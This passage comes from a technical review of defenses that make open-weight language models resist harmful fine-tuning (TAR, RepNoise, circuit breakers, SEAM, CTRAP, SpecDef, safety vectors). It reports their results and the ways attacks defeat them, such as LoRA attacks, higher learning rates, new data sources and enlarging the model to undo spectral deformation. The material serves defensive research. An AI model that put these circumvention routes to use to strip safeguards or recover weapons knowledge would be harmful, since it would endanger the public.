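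TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which does not have to survive fine-tuning. For refusals, this was the model's existing safety training. For weapons knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn its activations on hazardous text into noise. They assigned each token a fixed random vector and pushed the token's activations toward it, while continuing normal training on other text.

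The inner loop then picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. TAR measures the copy's safety on examples that the simulated attack did not use. For weapons knowledge, it measures entropy, which is high when the model is guessing and spreads its probability evenly over possible next tokens. For refusals, it uses the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common safety-training method. This loss is low when the model favors a refusal over a harmful answer.

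Finally, TAR updates the original weights to make the altered copy safer, and discards the copy. The full objective is

min over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E is the average over attacks in the prepared set, and L_TR is the safety loss on the copy. The two λs set the balance between safety and ability. The retain loss, L_retain, protects ordinary ability by adding two quantities, both measured on harmless text. One is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the other is the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had before this training began.

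Calculating how to change θ is difficult because L_TR depends on it only through 64 training updates. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is Jᵀ∇L_TR(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ) and the matrix J describes how a small change in each starting weight would alter every final weight. Computing this through all 64 updates would take far too much computation for an 8-billion-parameter model. TAR's first-order shortcut treats J as the identity matrix, as if shifting a starting weight would shift the same final weight by the same amount and affect no others.

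Suppose a simulated attack lowers one weight from 1.00 to 0.70, and the safety gradient at 0.70 gives a decrease of 0.01. TAR applies that decrease to the original weight, which becomes 0.99, without calculating how the change would have altered the course of the attack.

The shortcut becomes less accurate as attacks get longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which introduces a successor to TAR called PATCHER, derives a bound on the relative error. For plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the error is at most about

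η · [M₋·T_test + M₊·G·(T_test − T_train)]

Here T_train is the number of simulated steps, and T_test ≥ T_train is the number of steps in the real attack. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the gradients of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Simulating as many steps as the real attack takes removes the second term. The first term remains because it comes from ignoring J, and it grows with the length of the attack.

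Even with the shortcut, TAR takes a lot of compute. Hardening a model against weapons knowledge took 750 outer updates with 64 simulated steps each, or 48,000 simulated steps, on eight data-center GPUs. Tamirisa and colleagues saved some work by treating intermediate points in each run as shorter attacks, so one run supplies many examples.

### A safe end state or a smaller improvement

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) writes both Booster and TAR as an ordinary alignment loss plus λ·R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R is a penalty. Booster simulates one step and penalizes how much the model improves on harmful data, while TAR simulates many steps and penalizes only how unsafe the final model is.

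Suppose a simulated attack lowers one model's harmful loss from 5.0 to 4.0 and another's from 1.0 to 0.9. Booster's penalty is smaller for the second model because its loss fell by only 0.1, even though that model is much more likely to give harmful answers. A penalty based on the loss after the attack would be smaller for the first model.

TAR's goal is closer to what a publisher wants, but it is harder to train for. The obvious way to reward a safe end state is to raise the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, but that loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it until the model breaks down. This may be why Huang and colleagues' models collapsed when they tried a similar term while developing Booster. Tamirisa and colleagues also saw training diverge when they adapted MLAC to a large language model. After they capped the loss, it rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed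 low in later ones, so the attacker soon recovered.

Entropy avoids the first problem because it has a maximum, about 11.76 for the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. During TAR's training, entropy eventually stayed high throughout the simulated attack. The DPO loss used for refusals, by contrast, only requires the copy to keep preferring refusals, which does not necessarily make harmful answers harder to learn.

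### What TAR's developers measured

Tamirisa and colleagues tested for weapons-related knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous information instead of asking for that information directly, on the assumption that a model without the expert knowledge will also lack the hazardous information. Random guessing scores 25%, so a defense works if accuracy stays near that level after an attack.

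The table gives average results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Among the four simpler defenses in the main comparison, LLMU, an earlier method for removing knowledge, did best after attacks. The last column gives pre-attack accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects related to each type of weapon.

| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP after attacks, LLMU | WMDP after attacks, TAR | MMLU, no defense → TAR |
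|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

These gains in resistance are large, but the average drop of 10.6 points on MMLU is also large. A publisher can choose a different balance between the two. With a quarter of the weight on the tamper-resistance loss, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on MMLU, and its WMDP accuracy after attacks was 39.9%.

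The method's initial safeguard mainly hides biosecurity knowledge in the released model, while its training against simulated attacks makes that knowledge hard to recover. With the safeguard alone, biosecurity accuracy rose from 27.3% before attacks to 61.6% after them. With the simulated-attack training alone, it fell from 47.3% to 35.5%.

The claims became more modest between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used 28 test attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the published version, they used 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects, all of 500 steps, and claimed resistance only to "hundreds of steps". Between the two versions, they had found a bug that made the test attacks present their data in the same orders as the attacks simulated in training. After they fixed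 it, resistance was consistent for 500 steps in nearly all the attacks, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the data.

The preprint states that TAR was not robust to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA, an ordinary choice for an attacker. In the published biosecurity tests, two LoRA attacks brought WMDP accuracy back to 68% and 62%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%. In the other subjects, accuracy reached at most 38% under LoRA attacks.

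TAR was much less successful at preserving refusals, and the protection it gave was too small to justify making the model less safe and less capable before any fine-tuning attack. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 541 conversations with compliant answers to harmful requests, using five settings. They then tested it on HarmBench's harmful requests, in versions designed to get past refusals. After fine-tuning, the ordinary Llama model answered 72.5% of the requests on average and the TAR model 63.9%. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary model had answered only 14.7% and the TAR model 31.4%. TAR also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation rated out of 10, from 8.1 to 6.3.

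Harmless fine-tuning still worked in a small test. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. But when TAR withstood an attack, the model usually lost general ability. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that this is the attacker's problem, though they acknowledge that it could also affect an honest user whose data contains some hazardous material.

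### Simulating longer attacks

Much of TAR's cost comes from running a new attack for every update. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, runs one attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then reuses δ for the next 1,000 updates, each of which lowers

α·L(θ + δ) + (1 − α)·L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. The first term trains the model to stay safe when δ is added to its weights, and the second keeps the unaltered model safe. After 15 rounds, PATCHER has simulated only 4,500 steps of fine-tuning. The reuse is possible because the resulting error depends on the square of the learning rate, so it stays small for a while as the model moves away from the point where the attack began.

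PATCHER's developers hardened Qwen2.5-1.5B and then fine-tuned all its weights for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems. The harmful score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was 56.0% with plain safety training, 57.4% with Booster and 18.2% with PATCHER. TAR did worse than plain safety training, but the test was run by the developers of a rival method.

PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated 50 steps, improved quickly up to 300, and gained little beyond that. Replacing δ every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 reduced the harmful score from 18.2% to 8.8%, but required five times as many simulated attacks. With the default settings, hardening took 2.25 hours, compared with 1.00 for plain safety training and 2.50 for TAR.

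### Learning to generate attacks

AntiDote (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated training run with a second neural network that produces the attacker's changes directly. This network is an adversarial hypernetwork, meaning that it outputs weights for another network. AntiDote is unrelated to *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), which removes harmful parameters after fine-tuning.

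When the model processes a harmful prompt, the hypernetwork takes in the activations of a chosen layer and outputs a pair of LoRA matrices. Adding their product to that layer's weights gives a temporarily compromised model. Training then alternates between two phases. In the first, the hypernetwork learns to make the compromised model prefer harmful answers. In the second, the hypernetwork stays fixed while the defended model learns to keep preferring safe answers despite the added matrices. The defender's loss in this phase is

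−log σ(log p(safe answer) − log p(harmful answer))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and both probabilities come from the compromised model. If the safe answer's log-probability is higher by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If the harmful answer's is higher by 2, the loss is about 2.13. The hypernetwork's objective swaps the two answers.

AntiDote calculates its loss for ordinary ability on the model without the added matrices, so the attack does not distort this part of the training. This loss rewards good answers on general tasks and penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. "Bi-level" in the paper's title refers to the competing objectives of the attacker and the defender.

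Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. The average harmful score was 38.6% with plain safety training, 9.6% with Booster and 7.4% with AntiDote, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was about the same for all three. AntiDote's advantage over Booster is small, and Booster was slightly better on one of the ten models, Aya Expanse 8B. Booster also had a lower harmful score in a separate experiment with GSM8K, 6.5% against AntiDote's 8.8%.

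The researchers also ran 52 attacks, including manipulative prompts and changes to activations and weights. AntiDote had low harmful scores on most of them, although Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that used hypothetical scenarios or buried a harmful request among harmless instructions. Resistance to such prompts is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model will withstand fine-tuning.

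### Attacks outside the training set

All these methods train against a sample of attacks, but a real attacker can choose any attack. TAR minimizes the average loss over its prepared set, so a good result does not guarantee safety against the worst attack in that set, let alone one outside it. In the published biosecurity tests, TAR's WMDP accuracy averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks, but it was 30% or below in 18 of them and ranged from 43% to 68% in the other eight.

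The failures with LoRA fit this explanation. TAR's biosecurity training used six simulated attacks, all of which updated all of the model's weights. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that adding the missing kinds of attack to the training would fix such gaps, and they had already done this once. An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that used harmless and hazardous data in separate stages, and WMDP accuracy reached 58.7%. After they added a similar attack to the training, accuracy fell to 29.7%. This shows that developers can repair a known weakness, but also that TAR did not resist these attacks until it was trained against a similar one.

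Changing the data can have a similar effect. PATCHER's simulated attacks used harmful examples from BeaverTails. When the real attack used PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of safe and harmful answers, PATCHER still reduced the harmful score on AdvBench from 70.4% to 37.1%. When the attack used Toxic-DPO, the dataset from TAR's refusal tests, PATCHER reduced the score only from 76.1% to 71.4%.

AntiDote's attacker adapts during training, which should make it less predictable than a fixed list of attacks. But it can only produce LoRA matrices, and it generates them in one pass rather than through the many updates of a real fine-tuning run. Sanyal and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker isn't limited to a particular method or budget, which is much broader than the attacker they train against.

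An attacker can also fine-tune for longer. Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned models hardened with six defenses, including Booster, on harmful data for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the models were more harmful at the end than at the start, though some also lost general ability. They did not test TAR or AntiDote, so the results don't show how quickly the protection from those two methods would fade.

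## Scrambling harmful representations and making harmful fine-tuning self-defeating

Training against simulated attacks works best when the real attack resembles the simulated ones. Some researchers have instead targeted the model's internal representations (its activations) of harmful text, which every harmful fine-tuning run uses. If these contain nothing useful, an attacker has less information to use. Other researchers let the harmful training succeed but prepare the weights so that it ruins the model for every purpose, including the attacker's.

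### Removing what harmful fine-tuning builds on

Ordinary safety training seems to leave a model's harmful abilities in place and route around them, which would explain why a few bad examples bring them back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the underlying information instead. Their method, RepNoise, minimizes

ℓ_stability + α·ℓ_noise − β·ℓ_ascent

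Here ℓ_stability is the usual loss on safe answers, which preserves ordinary behavior. The middle term, ℓ_noise, measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random Gaussian noise. The last term, ℓ_ascent, is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. The coefficients α and β set the balance among the terms.

RepNoise includes the noise term because a model can give harmful answers a low probability while its earlier layers still contain everything needed to produce them. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. If the activations on harmful text were pure noise, the output could not depend on that text. RepNoise therefore applies both the noise term and the ascent term at every layer. It scrambles only the activations for the harmful answer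 and leaves out the question, which the safe and harmful examples share.

Rosati and colleagues used RepNoise to harden Llama-2-7b-Chat with 10,000 pairs of safe and harmful answers from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned both the hardened and the ordinary model on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful answers at three learning rates. A classifier rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Both models scored 0.05 before the attacks; afterward, the ordinary model scored between 0.47 and 0.74 and the hardened model between 0.08 and 0.13. Hardening without RepNoise's noise term gave scores between 0.26 and 0.77. RepNoise lowered the MMLU score by about one point, and the hardened model learned harmless tasks, such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data, as well as the ordinary one did.

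The attacker in these tests used the same examples as the defender, which is the best case for a defense. It made little difference when the researchers left five categories of harm out of the hardening and attacked with those, and no score exceeded 0.14. Changing the source of the data mattered much more. The hardened model scored 0.06 after an attack with a hundred BeaverTails examples, but 0.74 after an attack with a hundred examples built from harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had written for their tests. When the researchers added 230 other examples from that second source to the hardening, the score fell to 0.01. RepNoise evidently protects against text similar to the examples used in hardening, so a publisher would have to guess what data attackers will use.

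Rosati and colleagues also report a limit on the learning rate the defense can withstand. Their main tests went up to 8 × 10⁻⁵. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10,000 examples, the score was 0.74. A second pass over the same number of examples defeated the defense at lower rates too. Results also varied with the random seed. At 8 × 10⁻⁵, the hardened model withstood three passes with one seed but failed after one pass with another.

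Circuit breakers disturb harmful representations for a different reason. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Their method, representation rerouting, should derail the answer even after a jailbreak has worked. It trains LoRA matrices with two losses:

- on harmful text, ReLU(cos(h, h′))
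- on harmless text, ‖h − h′‖

where h is the original model's activation and h′ is the new one. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the harmful activations turn until they are perpendicular to their old direction and then feel no further push. All the weight is on the harmful loss at first, and by the end the two count equally.

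An aligned model rarely produces harmful activations, because it refuses first. To get around these refusals, Zou and colleagues removed the harmful requests from the training data and kept only the answers. Across ten test conditions, most of them jailbreaks, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral-7B. Llama's MT-Bench score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00, but its refusal rate on ordinary user prompts rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The models seemed robust partly because the attacks were weak. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached a 100% success rate by changing how the attack altered the model's input embeddings.

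Rerouting pushes harmful activations away from where they were without specifying where they should go. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, give them a destination. Their method, CRL, uses a triplet loss, a standard tool for teaching a model which items belong together. For harmful text it is

ReLU(d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m)

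where d is a distance, c is the average of the new harmful activations in the batch and m is a margin. With a margin of 0.5, an activation at distance 0.7 from the average and 0.4 from its old position has a loss of 0.8. Once it is 0.2 from the average and 0.9 from its old position, the loss is zero. A matching loss keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful cluster. A third term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones.

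Plain harmful requests are poor training material here too, since the model's activations may reflect only the refusal it is about to give. CRL therefore trains a small attack network, inserted at a random layer, to produce harmful activations that are hard to tell from harmless ones. Simko and colleagues report that the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama 3 8B fell from 29% to 5%. Like Zou and colleagues, they designed their method to resist hostile inputs. An attacker who can change the weights can instead use fine-tuning to move the activations back.

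### Whether the knowledge is gone

RepNoise's developers looked for signs that the harmful information was gone. When they froze the first ten layers during hardening, the model scored 0.73 after even the mildest attack, so the defense needs changes deep in the network. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a question and answer are harmful. The probes did significantly worse on a RepNoise model trained with a heavy weight on the ascent term.

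But that result came from an earlier version. On the version used in the main tests, which resisted attacks better, the probes' average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the ordinary model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Probes test whether harmful text can be recognized inside a model, not whether the model can write it. Still, if the better defense removed almost nothing that a probe can detect, it is doubtful that removal explains why it works.

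Measuring how fast a model relearns is a more direct test. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), whose first author also led RepNoise, compares defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The table shows the average number of fine-tuning steps before accuracy passed 60%.

| Model | Accuracy before | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 30 times higher |
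|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| Circuit breakers | 25.1% | about 300 | 33 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

Testing only the lowest rate would have misled a developer. RepNoise and TAR look like strong defenses at that rate, but RepNoise delayed the attacker by only ten steps when the rate was five times as high.

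A model whose developers had filtered hazardous text from its training data took 126 steps at the highest rate, about twice as many as TAR. The comparison is rough because this was a different model that learned more slowly to begin with, but it fits the idea that learning missing knowledge takes longer than recovering suppressed knowledge.

The model's general adaptability may also explain quick recovery. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a RepNoise version of Llama-2-7B on 500 harmful examples, and its advantage over an undefended model disappeared after about 400 steps. They argue that a model that reads well, reasons and picks up patterns quickly can use those skills to relearn a harmful task, even if it can no longer produce the answers the way it did before. If they are right, a capable model would still be easy to retrain after all its harmful knowledge was removed,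 at least where the attacker's data supplies what is missing.

These experiments don't separate the effects of leftover knowledge from those of fast learning, and both may contribute. Either way, RepNoise only delays harmful fine-tuning that uses data and learning rates close to those in its tests, and an attacker can run the training again with different settings.

### Making harmful training ruin the model

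If general ability makes relearning easy, a defender can try to make harmful training destroy that ability. Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing model blocked only one harmful task, while newer methods are designed so that harmful training damages everything else the model can do.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, do this with gradients. Their method, SEAM, minimizes

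L_unlearn + α·L_refuse + β·cos(g_harm, g_benign)

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. A small harmful training step of size η changes the ordinary loss by about −η·(g_harm · g_benign). If both gradients have length 2 and η is 0.01, a cosine of 0.5 means that each harmful step lowers the ordinary loss by 0.02. With a cosine of −0.5, each step raises it by 0.02. SEAM trains the cosine downward, so that learning to answer harmful requests means unlearning everything else.

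The other two terms support the cosine term. L_unlearn raises the loss on harmful data, so an attacker needs more steps, each of which damages the model. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, and without it the model was close to random guessing before any attack. Removing the cosine term left general ability largely intact after attacks, so the self-destruction comes from that term.

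Optimizing the cosine term directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. SEAM estimates their effect by computing each gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a distance ε away, and dividing the difference by ε. Hardening took about three times as long with the cosine term as without it. An ε of 0.001 worked, while 0.000001 and 0.01 either hurt the model before any attack or weakened the defense.

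In the most informative test, Wang and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7b using seven BeaverTails categories and attacked it with the other seven. Before the attack, SEAM's model averaged 50.9% on four standard tests of general ability, including MMLU.

| Attacker's learning rate | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 27.1% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
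| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.5% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.2% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.6% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 77.5% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The defense is weakest against the gentlest attack, whereas usually a higher learning rate defeats the defense. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmful score exceeds 10% while its general ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the attack in the first row narrowly succeeded with a harmful score of 11.7%, though this is less than half the undefended model's score.

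CTRAP reaches for the same result through a simulated step like Booster's. Yi and colleagues minimize

ℓ_align(θ) + λ·ℓ_collapse(θ − α·∇ℓ_harm(θ))

The first term is the ordinary alignment training loss. The second is evaluated after one simulated step of harmful training, and it is low when the model predicts the same fixed token, "error", whatever text comes before. Training therefore favors weights that work normally but would make the model produce "error" if someone fine-tuned it on harmful data. In one example, the attacked model began a sentence in reply to a harmful question and then repeated "error" until it reached its output limit.

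After fine-tuning on 100 to 500 examples, all of them harmful, Gemma2-9B had an average harmful score of 39.4% with plain safety training, 39.0% with Booster and 5.2% with CTRAP. When harmful examples made up 5% to 25% of an SST2 dataset, the averages were 16.2%, 10.2% and 2.1%. On such mixtures with Llama-2-7B, Booster did slightly better than CTRAP, at 3.1% against 3.6%. CTRAP made alignment training 2.8 times slower. It also needs tuning, since making λ ten times larger or the imagined step ten times shorter raised the harmful score from 2.2% to 12.2%.

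Two details make it less certain that a collapse explains these numbers. Gemma's harmful score was 2.5% after 300 harmful examples but 11.3% after 500, whereas a collapse that deepens with harmful training should lower the score. Yi and colleagues also describe the collapse loss as rising when the trap is triggered. By their formula it should fall, because a model that always writes "error" has a low collapse loss. They may have plotted a different quantity.

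Self-degraded defense, or *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trains the model in the ordinary way, with no simulated step, on about 8,000 harmful prompts paired with good answers to unrelated questions. Training minimizes −log p(unrelated answer | harmful prompt). For instance, a question about how to bully a child online is paired with a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A filter replaces any answer whose meaning is too close to that of its prompt.

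Chen and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning makes a harmful answer more probable and the model's original answer less probable. An ordinary aligned model would have refused, so it loses its refusals. An SDD model would have replied with a piece of good general writing, so they expect it to lose its ability to write well. This last step is weak, because a biography can become less probable as a reply to a question about bullying without becoming less probable when somebody asks for a biography. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that general accuracy falls under some settings of a simplified linear model.

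After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80.0% of the answers from ordinary Llama-2-7b-Chat received the worst harm rating, compared with none from the SDD version. With the base Llama-2-7b, which has no safety training, SDD reduced the share only from 43.3% to 18.1%. The SDD chat model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning and rose to 49.1% after harmless fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues don't report an MMLU score for an ordinary model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so part of the drop may be due to the harmful fine-tuning itself rather than SDD.

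SDD also makes a model answer harmful questions with irrelevant text instead of an explanation, even before any fine-tuning. A variant gives a one-sentence refusal before the irrelevant text, which Chen and colleagues concede is not how a person would decline.

When the weights are public, none of the three traps stops an attacker from trying again, because a collapse destroys only one copy and the attacker still has the original download. The attacker loses some computing time but learns which settings to avoid. Wang and colleagues tried attacks that also trained on ordinary tasks to preserve the model's general ability, and they report that SEAM withstood them. They leave to later work attacks designed specifically to pursue a harmful task while avoiding the trap. A fine-tuning service can limit repeated attempts because it keeps the weights and can turn away a customer whose runs keep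 collapsing.

### Slowing down all training

A defender can also make a model hard to train on anything. Gradient descent is stable only if its steps are small enough, and they must be smaller when the loss has higher curvature, which is how sharply its slope changes as the weights move. Below a certain size, the steps no longer change the model usefully. Rosati and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on a network's largest curvature that grows with the largest singular values of its weight matrices. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch an input. Increasing these values therefore increases the curvature.

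Spectral deformation (SpecDef) multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a large number and inserts an extra layer that cancels the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. A model with a single weight shows why training then breaks. Suppose the weight is 2 and is replaced by two weights in sequence, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. With a learning rate of 0.00001, an input of 1 and an error signal of 1, one gradient step would have moved the original weight by 0.00001. The same step moves the small new weight by 0.2. The large weight multiplies that change by 20,000, so the output jumps by about 4,000.

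SpecDef takes seconds to apply and had almost no effect on standard test scores. In the biosecurity test, a multiplier of 10,000 on five layers made an 8-billion-parameter Llama break down within about 13 steps at every learning rate. On harmful answers from BeaverTails, the same multiplier ruined only some runs at most learning rates, and ruining all of them required a multiplier of a million. Curvature-aware optimizers did not get around the defense when the multiplier was large enough.

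The paper then proves that an attacker can undo this protection by training a larger model. Under standard assumptions about the network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. An attacker who understands the defense can shrink an inflated singular value to its k-th root by training a model k times larger. When k is 3, for example, a value of a million falls to 100. The work required of the attacker grows in proportion to the size of the model, while the defender's multiplier has to grow exponentially to keep up. In an experiment on a model with 360 million parameters, undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as the defended model had, and undoing 10 million took about ten times as many.

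Rosati and colleagues conclude that slowing convergence can help against accidents but cannot secure a model against a determined attacker. They extend this conclusion to every defense that works by making harmful training take longer. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, suggests that hardening methods may share a limit against attackers who adapt. The theorem doesn't obviously cover SEAM's cosine term or CTRAP, which change what the model loses during training instead of how fast it learns. Nobody has proved either a comparable limit or a guarantee for them.

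### Whether honest customers could trigger a collapse

SpecDef prevents accidental damage to refusals by blocking fine-tuning on all data. A hospital could not adapt such a model to its own records. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might block training only on particular kinds of data, but they have not built one.

The traps interfere less with harmless fine-tuning. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three CTRAP models on SST2, GSM8K and AGNews, a news-topic classification task. On each task, average accuracy across the models stayed within a point of plain safety training. The largest loss was three points, for Qwen2-7B on GSM8K's math problems. SDD's general test scores rose slightly after harmless fine-tuning on chat conversations.

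Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the SEAM model on 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Its score for general ability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the share of safe test prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts.

The SEAM model did not collapse when 20% of an otherwise ordinary dataset was harmful, either. Its general ability was 50.8%, practically where it started. Wang and colleagues describe utility as degrading with the level of contamination, but their numbers show almost no degradation. This benefits a customer with a few bad examples in the data. Even without a collapse, SEAM protected the model in this case, keeping its harmful score at 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model.

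None of these tests covers a customer who needs harmful text for a good reason. A company that trains a model to write realistic scam messages for staff exercises, or abusive comments to test a moderation filter, would use data much like the data that sets off the trap. The weights contain no information about the customer's purpose. OR-Bench doesn't settle this, because both its questions and the answers used for training were harmless.

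A partial collapse might be worse for such a customer than a total one, because the customer would notice at once if the model kept repeating "error". In SEAM's test on unfamiliar categories, the second-gentlest attack lowered general ability by only about three points, which a small company could miss or blame on its own data. A fine-tuning service could detect the drop by running general tests after each job, but someone who downloads the weights may not know that the model contains a trap.

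RepNoise has no trap, but it still has drawbacks for honest users. In Rosati and colleagues' 2024 tests, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the RepNoise model's average harm rating from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point scale, while the ordinary model's rose from 1.02 to 1.68. The RepNoise model also fully answered only 71% of safe questions that sound unsafe, compared with 88% for the ordinary model. For a company concerned only about losing safety by accident, RepNoise was slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

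## Adding a safety vector or refusal direction back to the weights

Hardening has to happen before fine-tuning, so a model that has already lost its refusals needs repair instead. The simplest repairs subtract an unsafe model's weights from a safe model's and add the difference to the fine-tuned weights. Newer ones train a small reusable correction or write a refusal direction into the weights. Adding too little leaves the model unsafe, and adding too much harms its performance on the customer's task.

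### Task arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, showed that simple subtraction can capture much of what a model learns from fine-tuning. They define a task vector as

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

where θ_pre is the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft is the weights afterward. Applying the vector to a model with weights θ gives θ + λτ, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ moves the model away from the task.

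One of their experiments comes close to safety repair. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

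Ilharco and colleagues suggest that task vectors combine well because those for different tasks are nearly perpendicular, so moving along one barely changes the model's position along another. They measured this in image models, where vectors for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, overlapped more. Perpendicular vectors can still interfere because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that combined vectors can have effects that a linear model would not predict. The arithmetic also requires models with the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that had started from the same weights.

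### How RESTA repairs a model

The obvious way to get a safety vector is to subtract the pretrained model from the aligned one. But safety training usually makes a model more helpful as well as safer, so the difference would contain both changes. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, avoid this problem by making an unsafe copy of the aligned model. Their method, RESTA, has four steps:

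1. Fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on a few harmful questions with compliant answers, so that it loses its refusals but keeps most of its other abilities.
2. Subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's weights to get the safety vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a strength, γ.
4. Add the result to the fine-tuned model's weights.

In symbols, the repaired model is

θ_ft + γ·(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

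Suppose a model has only two weights, the first for safety and the second for the customer's task. The aligned model is (2.0, 1.0), its unsafe copy is (1.2, 1.1) and the fine-tuned model is (1.5, 1.8). Fine-tuning raised the task weight by 0.8 but lowered the safety weight by 0.5. The safety vector is the aligned model minus its unsafe copy, (2.0 − 1.2, 1.0 − 1.1) = (0.8, −0.1).

| Strength γ | Safety weight | Task weight |
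|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Adding half of the vector restores most of the lost safety with little loss of task performance. Adding all of it overshoots the aligned model's value of 2.0, which in a real model might mean refusing harmless requests. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the aligned one would give (1.75, 1.4), losing half of the improvement on the task.

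Bhardwaj and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a useful change minus λ times the safety vector, so adding back γ times the vector leaves a shortfall of λ − γ. In the example, a strength of 0.625 would restore the safety weight exactly, but we can calculate that strength only because we know how much safety the model lost. In practice λ is unknown, and the real damage may not lie along the safety vector.

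### What RESTA achieved

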